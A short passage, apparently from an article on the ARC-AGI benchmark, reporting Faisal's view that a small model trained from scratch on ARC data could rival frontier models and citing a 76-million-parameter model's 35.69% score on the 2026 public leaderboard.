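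He thinks a model trained from scratch on ARC data alone could beat frontier models on the benchmark, though he says he hasn't proved it. The gap between the two is still wide, but it has narrowed on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the 2026 competition's public leaderboard, five times the score of the 67-cent model.
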